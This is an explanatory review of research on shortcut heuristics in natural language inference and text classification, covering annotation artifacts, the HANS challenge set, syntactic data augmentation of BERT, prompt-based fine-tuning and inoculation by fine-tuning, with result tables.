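# Small counterexample sets for breaking heuristics in natural language inference and text classification

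## The task, the heuristics and what counts as a counterexample

A text classifier is a program that assigns one label from a fixed set to a piece of text. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, flag abusive comments, or decide whether one sentence follows from another. Modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and more than one rule usually fits those examples. If most training reviews that mention horror are negative, the rule "horror means negative" will score well. A heuristic is a rule like this, which gives the right label on most training examples but is not valid for the task. The easily detected property it relies on (the word "horror") is a shortcut feature, and the property that determines the label (the reviewer's verdict) is the intended feature.

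Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to break heuristics by adding a fairly small number of counterexamples to the training data. A counterexample is a correctly labelled example on which the heuristic gives the wrong answer. Most of this work is on natural language inference.

### Natural language inference

The input in natural language inference (NLI) is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs may be old and there may be no stick.

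Those sentences come from the instructions for the crowdworkers who wrote the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Each worker read a photo's caption, without seeing the photo, and wrote one new caption for each of the three labels. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way. Both captions in a pair refer to the same photo, which addresses an old difficulty in deciding what counts as a contradiction. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more workers independently chose a label, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of these cases.

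Because captions are short and concrete, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres of English, including government reports, fiction and telephone conversations. The resulting dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. Most of the experiments on heuristics use it as the training set. In-distribution accuracy is usually measured on MNLI test pairs from the same sources as the training pairs.

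The usual model is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. In pretraining, BERT learns from a large body of unlabelled text by predicting hidden words from the words on either side. In fine-tuning, the researcher adds one output layer for the task and continues training on labelled examples, here sentence pairs. BERT reached 86.7% on MNLI, a record at the time. It is small and old by today's standards, but much of the evidence about counterexample sets comes from BERT and closely related models.

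### What the crowdworkers left behind

People who have to write many sentences fall back on formulas. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) inferred several from word counts in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Workers could write an entailed sentence by replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some", and a neutral one by adding a purpose or a reason. They could write a contradiction by adding "nobody" or "never", or by saying that the person in the caption was asleep. The dogs example in the instructions probably added to the problem, since its entailed sentence contains "animals" and "outdoors", and both words are associated with entailment across SNLI.

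These traces, called annotation artifacts, are strong enough that many labels can be predicted without the premise. A bag-of-words classifier that received only the hypothesis got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI right, compared with 34% to 36% for always guessing the most common label. The strongest of three full NLI models that Gururangan and colleagues retrained scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs this classifier had labeled correctly and 72.7% on the rest. The problem is not limited to SNLI and MNLI. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) examined ten datasets, and a hypothesis-only model clearly beat the majority guess in six of them.

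Word overlap between the two sentences is another cue, though a model needs the premise to use it. Deleting words from a caption is about the quickest way to write something it entails. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, against 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. The three classes are nearly equal in size, so a hypothesis with full overlap is an entailment about 96% of the time, and a model can improve its accuracy on the dataset by using this cue.

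These examples are all labelled correctly, but the cues are unevenly distributed across the labels, so deleting the suspicious examples is a poor fix. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that if every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would occur mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which would be a new artifact. They preferred to balance the cues across the labels, and adding counterexamples is one way to do that.

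Newer data has the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) replaced the crowdworkers with language models, and hypothesis-only classifiers still did well on the models' output. *SEA-NLI* (2026) presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures and tests a heuristic on it that uses only word overlap, predicting entailment where overlap is highest, contradiction in the middle and neutral where it is lowest. The heuristic's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 57% before filtering and 40% on the hardest filtered subset.

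### Three nested heuristics

The best-studied heuristics in NLI are the three that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) describe in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. Each predicts entailment from the form of the sentences, regardless of what the sentences mean.

| Heuristic | Predict entailment whenever the hypothesis is... | Right | Wrong | MNLI pairs for / against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | made up only of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 / 261 |
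| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words in the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | a complete phrase or clause of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

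The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. A constituent is a unit in a sentence's parse tree, the diagram of how its words group together. In these examples a constituent's words are adjacent, so it is also a subsequence, an unbroken run of words from the premise. A subsequence need not be a constituent, however. "The lawyer danced" is a subsequence of "The senator near the lawyer danced", but it is not a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and the senator is the one who danced.

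The counts in the last column nest in the same way. Of the 72 MNLI training pairs that contradict the subsequence heuristic, 58 also contradict the constituent heuristic. That leaves 14 pairs, out of nearly 393,000, that contradict the subsequence heuristic but not the constituent one. The lexical overlap heuristic gives the right answer on 89% of the pairs it applies to, and the other two are each right on about 95% of theirs.

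Of the 261 pairs that contradict the word-overlap heuristic, 133 are weak evidence against it because the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get all of these right by learning another shallow rule, that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction, and still use word overlap everywhere else. Some of the other 128 do depend on structure (if consistency is a subcategory of accuracy, accuracy is not a subcategory of consistency), but they are very few. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports a higher count of 727 non-entailment pairs with every hypothesis word in the premise, probably because the two teams matched words differently. On either count, the contradicting pairs are under 0.2% of the training set.

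### The HANS challenge set

If the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, a model that relies on overlap will still score well. A challenge set is a test set designed to make such a model fail. McCoy and colleagues built one called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) from sentence templates. Each heuristic has five templates on which it gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. One of the latter has the premise "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]", with the second noun and the verb as the hypothesis. The 30 templates have 1,000 examples each, for a total of 30,000 pairs. The examples for one heuristic never fall under a narrower one, so a subsequence pair is never also a constituent pair.

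McCoy and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations for failure. They chose vocabulary so that any noun could plausibly do any of the actions. A pair like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" would be useless, because a model could reject the second sentence as absurd without comparing it to the first. They also required every verb to occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern that HANS uses, so that no model would fail because its training data lacked examples such as "believed" followed by a clause.

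HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Merging neutral and contradiction into non-entailment avoids disputes over pairs such as "The judge helped the actor" and "The actor helped the judge". The second sentence could be true given the first, which makes the pair neutral, but most readers would take the first to suggest that the second is false. If a model has three labels, its neutral and contradiction answers both count as non-entailment. Chance accuracy is 50%. A model that follows the heuristics perfectly also scores 50% overall, with 100% on the entailment half and 0% on the non-entailment half, so the non-entailment score is the one to look at.

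McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and three other models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them along a parse tree. The table gives the accuracy of all four models in percent.

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS entailment, lowest of the three heuristics | Non-entailment: lexical overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
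| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT's few successes were uneven. It correctly classified 39% of the pairs with one kind of conjunction ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail that the actor saw the doctor) but none of the pairs that swap subject and object.

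People also find HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors follow a different pattern from the models'. The 95 crowdworkers who passed some simple control questions averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% for crowdworkers on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists unfamiliar with the dataset averaged 97% on HANS. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so a habit of answering "entailment" whenever the words matched does not explain their errors.

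McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to the training data rather than the models. BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which would be hard without some way of telling subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on the swapped pairs. It seems to have had the grammatical information but learned too little from MNLI about how to use it. Retraining on HANS-like examples largely removed the failure, which fits this explanation. Architecture also played a part, since SPINN was trained on the same pairs as the first two models and did somewhat better on two of the three heuristics.

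The basic result has held up, though the exact numbers vary considerably. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT again scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5%, give or take almost ten points, on the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) measured 29% for BERT over all the non-entailment pairs, compared with an average of 12% across McCoy and colleagues' three figures. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but about ten times as much pretraining text, got 48%. Because baselines vary this much, a gain on HANS is meaningful only relative to the baseline from the same experiment.

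### Genre words and identity terms

Outside NLI, the shortcut feature is often a single word. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) examined which words a simple linear classifier weighted most heavily after training on film reviews. "Romantic" counted towards a positive verdict and "horror" towards a negative one. More oddly, "my" also counted as positive and "script" as negative. Kaushik and colleagues suggest testing whether a feature is a mere shortcut by changing it and checking whether the label still applies. For example, turning a bad horror film into a bad romance leaves the review negative. The test also works for word overlap, since one can reword a hypothesis without changing its truth.

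In toxicity detection the shortcut can do harm. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied classifiers for rude or disrespectful comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and found that early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all training comments, so a comment with the word was six times as likely as the average comment to be toxic. In the held-out sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic, and a classifier that treated the word as an insult would be right about most of them.

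### Shortcut-only and intended-only counterexamples

A heuristic predicts a label from a shortcut feature instead of the intended one, and a counterexample can have either feature without the other. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) distinguishes these two kinds of counterexample and varies both in a toy task. A shortcut-only counterexample has the shortcut feature without the intended one. For word overlap, that is a pair whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words but does not follow from it, such as the example above about the doctors and the lawyer. An intended-only counterexample has the intended feature without the shortcut, so the hypothesis follows from the premise but uses different words. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", and the two sentences share no words.

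Strictly, the second pair is a counterexample only to a stronger heuristic, one that adds the rule "low overlap means non-entailment". "High overlap means entailment" doesn't apply to a pair without overlap. Models do appear to learn the added rule. Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and sorted SNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. At full overlap, BERT was right on 99.7% of entailments and 13.3% of non-entailments. Where the share was above zero but below a fifth, it was right on 55.5% of entailments and 96.7% of non-entailments. HANS cannot detect the failure on low-overlap entailments, because all its hypotheses are made of words from the premise. It may also overstate how widely models fail on high-overlap non-entailments, because BERT was right on 83% of non-entailments between 80% and full overlap.

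Shortcut-only pairs take much less work to produce than intended-only pairs, at least for word overlap. A script can swap the subject and object of "The doctors visited the lawyer", label the result non-entailment, and repeat with other nouns and verbs. The template guarantees both the overlap and the label, so nobody has to read the output. For an intended-only pair, someone has to express the thought in new words and then check that it still follows from the premise. One SNLI hypothesis about young people playing poker at a table, for example, has "youthful human beings" gathered around "a flat surface". Even if the new sentence avoids the premise's words, it may contain some other cue, such as a generic noun that is itself associated with entailment. Jha and colleagues doubt that one can ever separate the meaning of a sentence from all such cues at once. They class most of the applied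 work on augmentation up to 2020 as shortcut-only.

Single-word shortcuts are easier to deal with. A toxic comment without the word "gay" is an intended-only example, and 97% of the toxic comments in Dixon and colleagues' data were of this kind. The data lacked harmless comments that contain the word, but these were easy to find. Dixon and colleagues took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to restore the balance for the most skewed identity terms, and assumed that all of them were non-toxic. They had 1,000 of the passages labelled as a check, and 99.5% were non-toxic. Adding the passages to the 127,820 original comments improved the classifier on test sentences with identity terms and left its general performance almost unchanged. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not produce this improvement. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for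 Text Classification* (2019) compared an early toxicity model with a later one that used this kind of balancing. The later model still scored harmless sentences with "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual" too high, though by less than the early one.

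## The view that a few examples connect knowledge the model already has

McCoy and colleagues attributed BERT's failure on HANS mostly to the MNLI training data. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a testable claim, the Missed Connection Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that pretraining has already taught BERT to work out who did what to whom, but the fine-tuned model doesn't use this knowledge because very few MNLI pairs show that it matters for inference. The rival Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis is that BERT's pretrained representations (the vectors it computes for each word in a sentence) lack the information about who did what to whom. Each hypothesis could be true of some constructions and false of others.

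The two explanations make different predictions about augmentation. If BERT already has the knowledge of syntax and only lacks the connection between it and inference, a small set of examples of one construction should supply that connection. Accuracy should also rise on constructions that the set doesn't contain, because they all draw on the same knowledge. If BERT lacks the knowledge itself, it has to learn from scratch how each construction affects inference. That should take larger sets, and learning one construction should help little with the others.

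### Swapping subjects and objects

Min and colleagues searched MNLI for sentences with a transitive verb whose subject and object were full noun phrases, not pronouns. They left out the verbs "be" and "have" and the noisy telephone transcripts. A script then applied either inversion, which swaps the subject and object and usually changes the meaning, or passivization, which turns an active sentence into a passive one with the same meaning.

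Each transformation came in two versions. The original-premise version keeps the MNLI premise and transforms the hypothesis. The transformed-hypothesis version discards the premise and pairs the original hypothesis with its transformation. For example, one MNLI pair has the premise "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" and the hypothesis "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", labelled entailment. For transformed-hypothesis inversion, the script uses the original hypothesis as the premise, swaps its subject and object to produce the new hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labels the pair neutral.

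| Version | Premise | New hypothesis | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inversion, original premise | the source premise | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection. | non-entailment |
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | the source hypothesis | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection. | non-entailment |
| Passivization, original premise | the source premise | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection. | entailment (as in the source) |
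| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | the source hypothesis | 16 El Grecos are contained by the small collection. | entailment |
| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | the source hypothesis | This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos. | non-entailment |

Original-premise inversion only works on entailed pairs and yielded 1,215 examples, so Min and colleagues capped every large set at that number. They randomly sampled 405 examples for each medium set and 101 for each small one. They report that the MNLI training set has 297,000 pairs (the full release has 392,702), so even a large set added only about 0.4%. They also built a control set by shuffling the words of both sentences in a pair and assigning a random label.

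They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI plus one set at a time, with five random seeds for most sets and 15 for each size of the most successful one. The baseline was the 100 runs on MNLI alone described in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). Those runs had nearly identical MNLI scores, but their scores on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%, so averages over five seeds are rough. One of the small inversion sets scored 7%, compared with the baseline average of 28%, and the difference may well be noise.

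### What improved

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84% or 85% with every set. On the non-entailed overlap pairs, transformed-hypothesis inversion raised accuracy from 28% to 46% with 101 examples, 71% with 405 and 73% with 1,215. The shuffled control reached at most 35%.

Original-premise inversion reached only 44%, perhaps because its pairs are not always counterexamples to the overlap heuristic. In the El Grecos example, the pair is not a counterexample because the word "contain" does not occur in the original premise. In the transformed-hypothesis version, both sentences have the same words apart from verb agreement, so every correctly labelled pair is a counterexample.

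The paper's appendix reports results by construction. The table shows accuracy in percent for the ten overlap constructions in HANS, with transformed-hypothesis inversion. The third column shows whether the words of the hypothesis appear in the same order as in the premise.

| Construction | Example | Same order? | MNLI only | +101 | +405 | +1,215 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Non-entailment** | | | | | | |
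| Subject/object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | no | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | no | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | no | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | no | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
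| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | yes | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| **Entailment** | | | | | | |
| Untangled relative clause | The athlete who the judges saw called the manager. → The judges saw the athlete. | no | 98 | 94 | 74 | 76 |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourists by the actor called the authors. → The tourists called the authors. | yes | 100 | 98 | 85 | 86 |
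| Relative clause | The actors that danced saw the author. → The actors saw the author. | yes | 99 | 98 | 89 | 89 |
| Conjunction | The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors. → The secretaries saw the actors. | yes | 83 | 78 | 68 | 66 |
| Passive | The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | no | 100 | 99 | 67 | 67 |

The perfect score on swapped subjects and objects is the least surprising result, since the added pairs have the same structure, though their vocabulary is different and messier. The gains on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions are the main evidence for the Missed Connection Hypothesis, because the script wasn't designed to teach any of them.

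Accuracy improved little on the other two heuristics. With the large set, it rose from 5% to 23% on non-entailed subsequence pairs and from 13% to 18% on non-entailed constituent pairs. The model did much better on one subsequence construction, "NP/S", than on the rest, with accuracy rising from 2% to 50%. In these cases, the noun phrase after the verb looks like its object but is the subject of a new clause, so, for example, "The managers heard the secretary resigned" does not entail "The managers heard the secretary".

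### The cost where the heuristic is right

Accuracy fell on every construction in the lower half of the table. Across all entailed overlap pairs it fell from 96% to 77%, so some of the gain must come from the model answering "non-entailment" more often. Averaging the two halves removes this effect, since a model that only changes how often it gives each answer stays at 50%. The large inversion set still raised BERT's average from 62% to 75% on overlap pairs, but only from 52% to 54% on subsequence pairs. Even the NP/S result looks weaker, because accuracy fell by 21 and 28 points on two entailed constructions with hypotheses of the same form, such as "The authors called the judges near the doctor" followed by "The authors called the judges".

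The score on the whole of HANS rose from 57% to 62%. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) repeated the unaugmented baseline with ten seeds in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* and got 52%, so two measurements of the same baseline can differ by as much as this gain.

Longer training on MNLI alone can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, compared BERT after one and six passes through the data. Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 4% to 44%, but accuracy on entailed ones fell from 97% to 62%, which left the average close to chance and below the result with the inversion set. With the larger version of BERT, however, longer training raised the average from 59% to 75% without any added examples. The few counterexamples already in MNLI seem to be enough for a larger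 model that is trained on them more times.

The labelling probably contributed to the losses. Min and colleagues labelled every inverted sentence neutral without checking. If the buyer met the seller, the seller presumably met the buyer, so some of these labels are wrong. Some of the sentences are also odd ("A lot of noise made the carriage"). These flaws didn't hurt accuracy on MNLI, but MNLI has few pairs they could affect. A bigger problem may be that the inversion set contains no entailments, so nothing in it keeps BERT from learning to treat overlap in general as evidence against entailment.

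Min and colleagues report that inversion alone was more effective than inversion combined with passivization. At medium size, it scored 71% on non-entailed overlap pairs, against 64% for the combination. But they kept the total size fixed by discarding half of the examples, so the combined set had only about 200 inversions. Inversion alone scored 46% with 101 examples and 71% with 405, so 64% is about what one would expect from 200, and the passives may not have done any harm. They may even have helped, since many of them are entailments with high overlap. The combined set scored 92% on entailed overlap pairs, against 77% for inversion alone, and 65% on HANS overall, against 63%, so it looks like the better choice for someone who wants a better classifier.

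### Does the spread show that the knowledge was already there?

The spread of the improvement doesn't establish that BERT already had the relevant knowledge, because BERT may have learned a simpler rule from the inverted pairs, that a hypothesis doesn't follow if its words are in a different order from the premise. Applying this rule requires only comparing word positions, not grammar. In the table's examples, the rule gives the right answer on all four non-entailed constructions that improved greatly and the wrong one on passives, which barely improved. It also fails on every non-entailed subsequence or constituent pair, because those hypotheses keep the premise's word order by definition. Among the entailed constructions, accuracy fell by 22 and 33 points where the order changes and by 10 to 17 points where it doesn't.

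Such a rule accounts for most of the pattern, but not for the gain on NP/S. BERT clearly didn't follow the rule strictly, or it would have failed on all the entailed passives. The shuffled control doesn't exclude the rule, because the shuffled pairs had random labels and so could not have taught BERT that a change of order means non-entailment. A better control would have scrambled only the hypothesis and labeled every pair neutral.

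The prediction about set size is also hard to apply. Nobody knows how many examples BERT would need if it lacked the knowledge, so it is unclear whether 405 is few. For comparison, in *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and tested them alongside the public model, which had seen about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on tasks where a grammatical feature (such as whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form) and a surface feature (such as whether the sentence contains "the") predicted the label equally well. They also used separate control tasks to check that a model could use each feature when it was the only one available.

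Most models, even those with little pretraining, passed the controls but still relied on the surface feature. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical feature when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training examples were counterexamples. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and the public model sometimes needed none. This supports the idea behind the Missed Connection Hypothesis, that a model can have a feature and not use it. It also weakens one of the tests, because a model may need many examples even when it already has the knowledge.

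Examining a model's internal representations is a more direct way to find out what it has learned. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from BERT's representation of a noun whether it was a subject or an object. They used the same pretrained BERT as Min and colleagues. The test included swapped sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef", where the words themselves suggest the wrong answer. Probes on BERT's higher layers were highly accurate on both the normal and the swapped sentences. When Papadimitriou and colleagues moved words by up to two places, which roughly preserves their positions, the probes did no better than chance on nouns in unexpected roles, so BERT represents more than which noun comes first.

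Fine-tuning on MNLI doesn't erase this information. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) ran probes before and after fine-tuning in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*. The score for semantic roles (who did what to whom) fell by 0.4 points from 92.9, and the score for grammatical dependencies fell by 0.5 from 95.5. Two fine-tuning runs can differ by that much. The probes are therefore good evidence that the model had knowledge of subjects and objects all along. They are better evidence than the spread across constructions, although they can't show that the augmented model began to use that knowledge.

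### The failure on passives

Min and colleagues took the poor result on passives as a sign that the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis may hold for that construction. Averaged over the entailed and non-entailed halves, accuracy on passives fell from about chance to 40% with the large inversion set. The 100 baseline runs also suggest that passives are unusual. For every other non-entailed overlap construction, some runs scored modestly above chance because of a lucky random seed, but no run did so on passives.

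BERT probably doesn't lack general knowledge of passives. In *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?*, Petty, Wilson and Frank (2022) taught BERT two invented nouns, "thax" for things that people give and "ricket" for those who receive them. They trained only the representations of these two words, using a few active sentences such as "I gave the teacher a thax". BERT then put the right noun in the right place in passive sentences 100% of the time, so it must apply some of its knowledge of roles in active sentences to passive ones. However, the experiment covers only things given and their recipients, while the HANS pairs depend on who performed the action.

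Accuracy on non-entailed HANS passives was 1% with the large passivization set, compared with 13% with inversion. This is weak evidence about what BERT knows, because the passivization examples were poorly suited to the test. They have an active premise and a passive hypothesis, whereas HANS has the reverse. The passive hypothesis also adds words such as "is" and "by", so these pairs do not contradict the overlap heuristic in its strict form. None of these studies used the obvious alternative, a set that pairs passive premises with active hypotheses that wrongly reverse who did what to whom.

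### The same model before and after fine-tuning

If the knowledge comes from pretraining, a model should rely less on overlap before fine-tuning. BERT in its usual form can't do NLI before fine-tuning because its output layer starts out random. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, avoided this problem by turning the task into word prediction. They gave RoBERTa-large the premise, a question mark, a blank and the hypothesis, and compared the probabilities of three words in the blank: "yes" for entailment, "maybe" for neutral and "no" for contradiction. This works without fine-tuning (zero-shot), and the same weights can later be fine-tuned without adding a new output layer.

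They fine-tuned the model on 16 to 512 examples per label from MNLI, SNLI and a set of Quora question pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Each dataset has a challenge set with high word overlap: HANS for MNLI, the Scramble Test for SNLI and PAWS for QQP. The table gives accuracy in percent, or F1 for the question pairs. All fine-tuned rows use 512 examples per label.

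| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble | QQP | PAWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 51.1 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 84.3 | 54.8 | 88.1 | 50.1 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| Fine-tuned, weights held near their old values | 82.7 | 60.2 | 87.6 | 55.4 | 81.5 | 37.1 |
| Fine-tuned, lowest 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 | 78.6 | 35.6 |

The model got much better at each task and worse at the matching challenge set. The change was greatest on the overlap pairs in HANS, where accuracy on non-entailments fell below 10% while accuracy on entailments reached 100%. The zero-shot model was weak at NLI, getting about half of MNLI right with three labels to choose from. But its 62.6% on HANS shows some real sensitivity to structure, because a mere preference for "no" would not lift it above 50%. Three other prompts gave nearly the same result,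 and smaller models showed the same pattern with lower scores throughout.

Utama and colleagues also checked whether longer training or more data was responsible. A model trained on 32 examples per label, for as many steps as one pass through 512, still did better on HANS than one trained on 512. They concluded that the amount of data matters more, probably because most NLI pairs with high overlap support the heuristic. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports a similar decline later in training. RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS after training on about a quarter of MNLI, made up of hard examples, but lost its performance on HANS when a further 13% of more biased data was added. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained the much larger Llama-2-7B on synthetic pairs in which every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did.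 Its accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs dropped towards zero.

The remedy that Utama and colleagues propose adds no examples. It penalizes the model for moving away from its pretrained weights, so that it minimizes

α · L + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L is the ordinary training loss, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its pretrained value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor α grows during training, so the penalty dominates early and the task takes over later. This recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points that fine-tuning had cost on HANS, for a loss of 1.6 points on MNLI. It recovered about a third of the loss on the other two challenge sets. The benefit was largest with around 32 examples per label. Freezing the lower layers gave mixed results and cost much more accuracy on the tasks themselves.

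This also supports the Missed Connection Hypothesis. Min and colleagues added examples that call for syntax, whereas Utama and colleagues protected whatever sensitivity to it the model already had. Utama and colleagues describe the problem as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old ability when a network trains on something new. Given Merchant and colleagues' probes, that term may be too strong, at least for BERT, because the information survives fine-tuning but the model stops relying on it.

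This decline does not occur in all models. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) repeated this kind of experiment with OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters. In the smallest models, more MNLI data raised accuracy on MNLI but left it low on the overlap pairs in HANS, consistent with the results of Utama and colleagues. In the larger models, more data improved accuracy on both. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the earlier result to the size of RoBERTa-large (350 million parameters). Large models apparently make the connection from ordinary training data, which fits what Bandel and colleagues found with longer training.

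Researchers disagree in a similar way about fine-tuning large language models. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) says the dominant view is that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities from pretraining, which would explain why about 1,000 examples can be enough. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) objects that much of the evidence comes from tasks the models could already do. Fine-tuning produced new circuits, the networks of connected components that carry out a computation, on mathematical tasks that the models initially did poorly on.

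## The view that small sets repair only the pattern they contain

A script that generates counterexamples introduces its own regularities, much as crowdworkers do. It may use the same sentence frames, add the same phrase to every example or give every example the same label. A model can learn these regularities and pass a challenge set that shares them without handling any other text differently. On this view, a higher score on the challenge set is weak evidence that the model has improved at the task. The view also implies, contrary to the Missed Connection Hypothesis, that performance on examples unlike the added ones should not improve and may get worse.

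### Inoculation by fine-tuning

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposes a way to find out why a model fails a challenge set. The original training data may lack the relevant examples, or the model may be unable to handle them. The procedure has three steps.

1. Train the model on the original dataset, then measure its accuracy on the original test set and on the challenge set. The difference is the performance gap.
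2. Continue training on a few challenge examples alone, and stop when accuracy on held-out original data has not improved for five passes. Repeat this with different numbers of examples, up to 1,000.
3. Measure accuracy on both test sets again.

In Outcome 1, the gap closes and accuracy on the original test set does not fall much. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot in the original training data. In Outcome 2, neither score changes much, which they attribute to a weakness in the model. In Outcome 3, accuracy on the original test set falls, whatever happens on the challenge set. The two datasets must conflict, perhaps because their labels have different proportions or because one has artifacts that the other lacks.

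Liu and colleagues applied the procedure to five of the six "stress tests" from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018), using ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model, both trained on MNLI. Naik and colleagues generated these tests automatically after analysing the errors of leading models. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) credits them with introducing the term "stress test".

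| Stress test | Construction | Challenge accuracy after inoculation | MNLI accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word overlap | adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | over 90% of ESIM's gap closes with 100 examples | stays high |
| Negation | adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | over 90% of ESIM's gap closes with 100 examples | stays high |
| Spelling errors | misspells a word, such as "ordets" for "orders" | little change | little change |
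| Length mismatch | adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | little change | little change |
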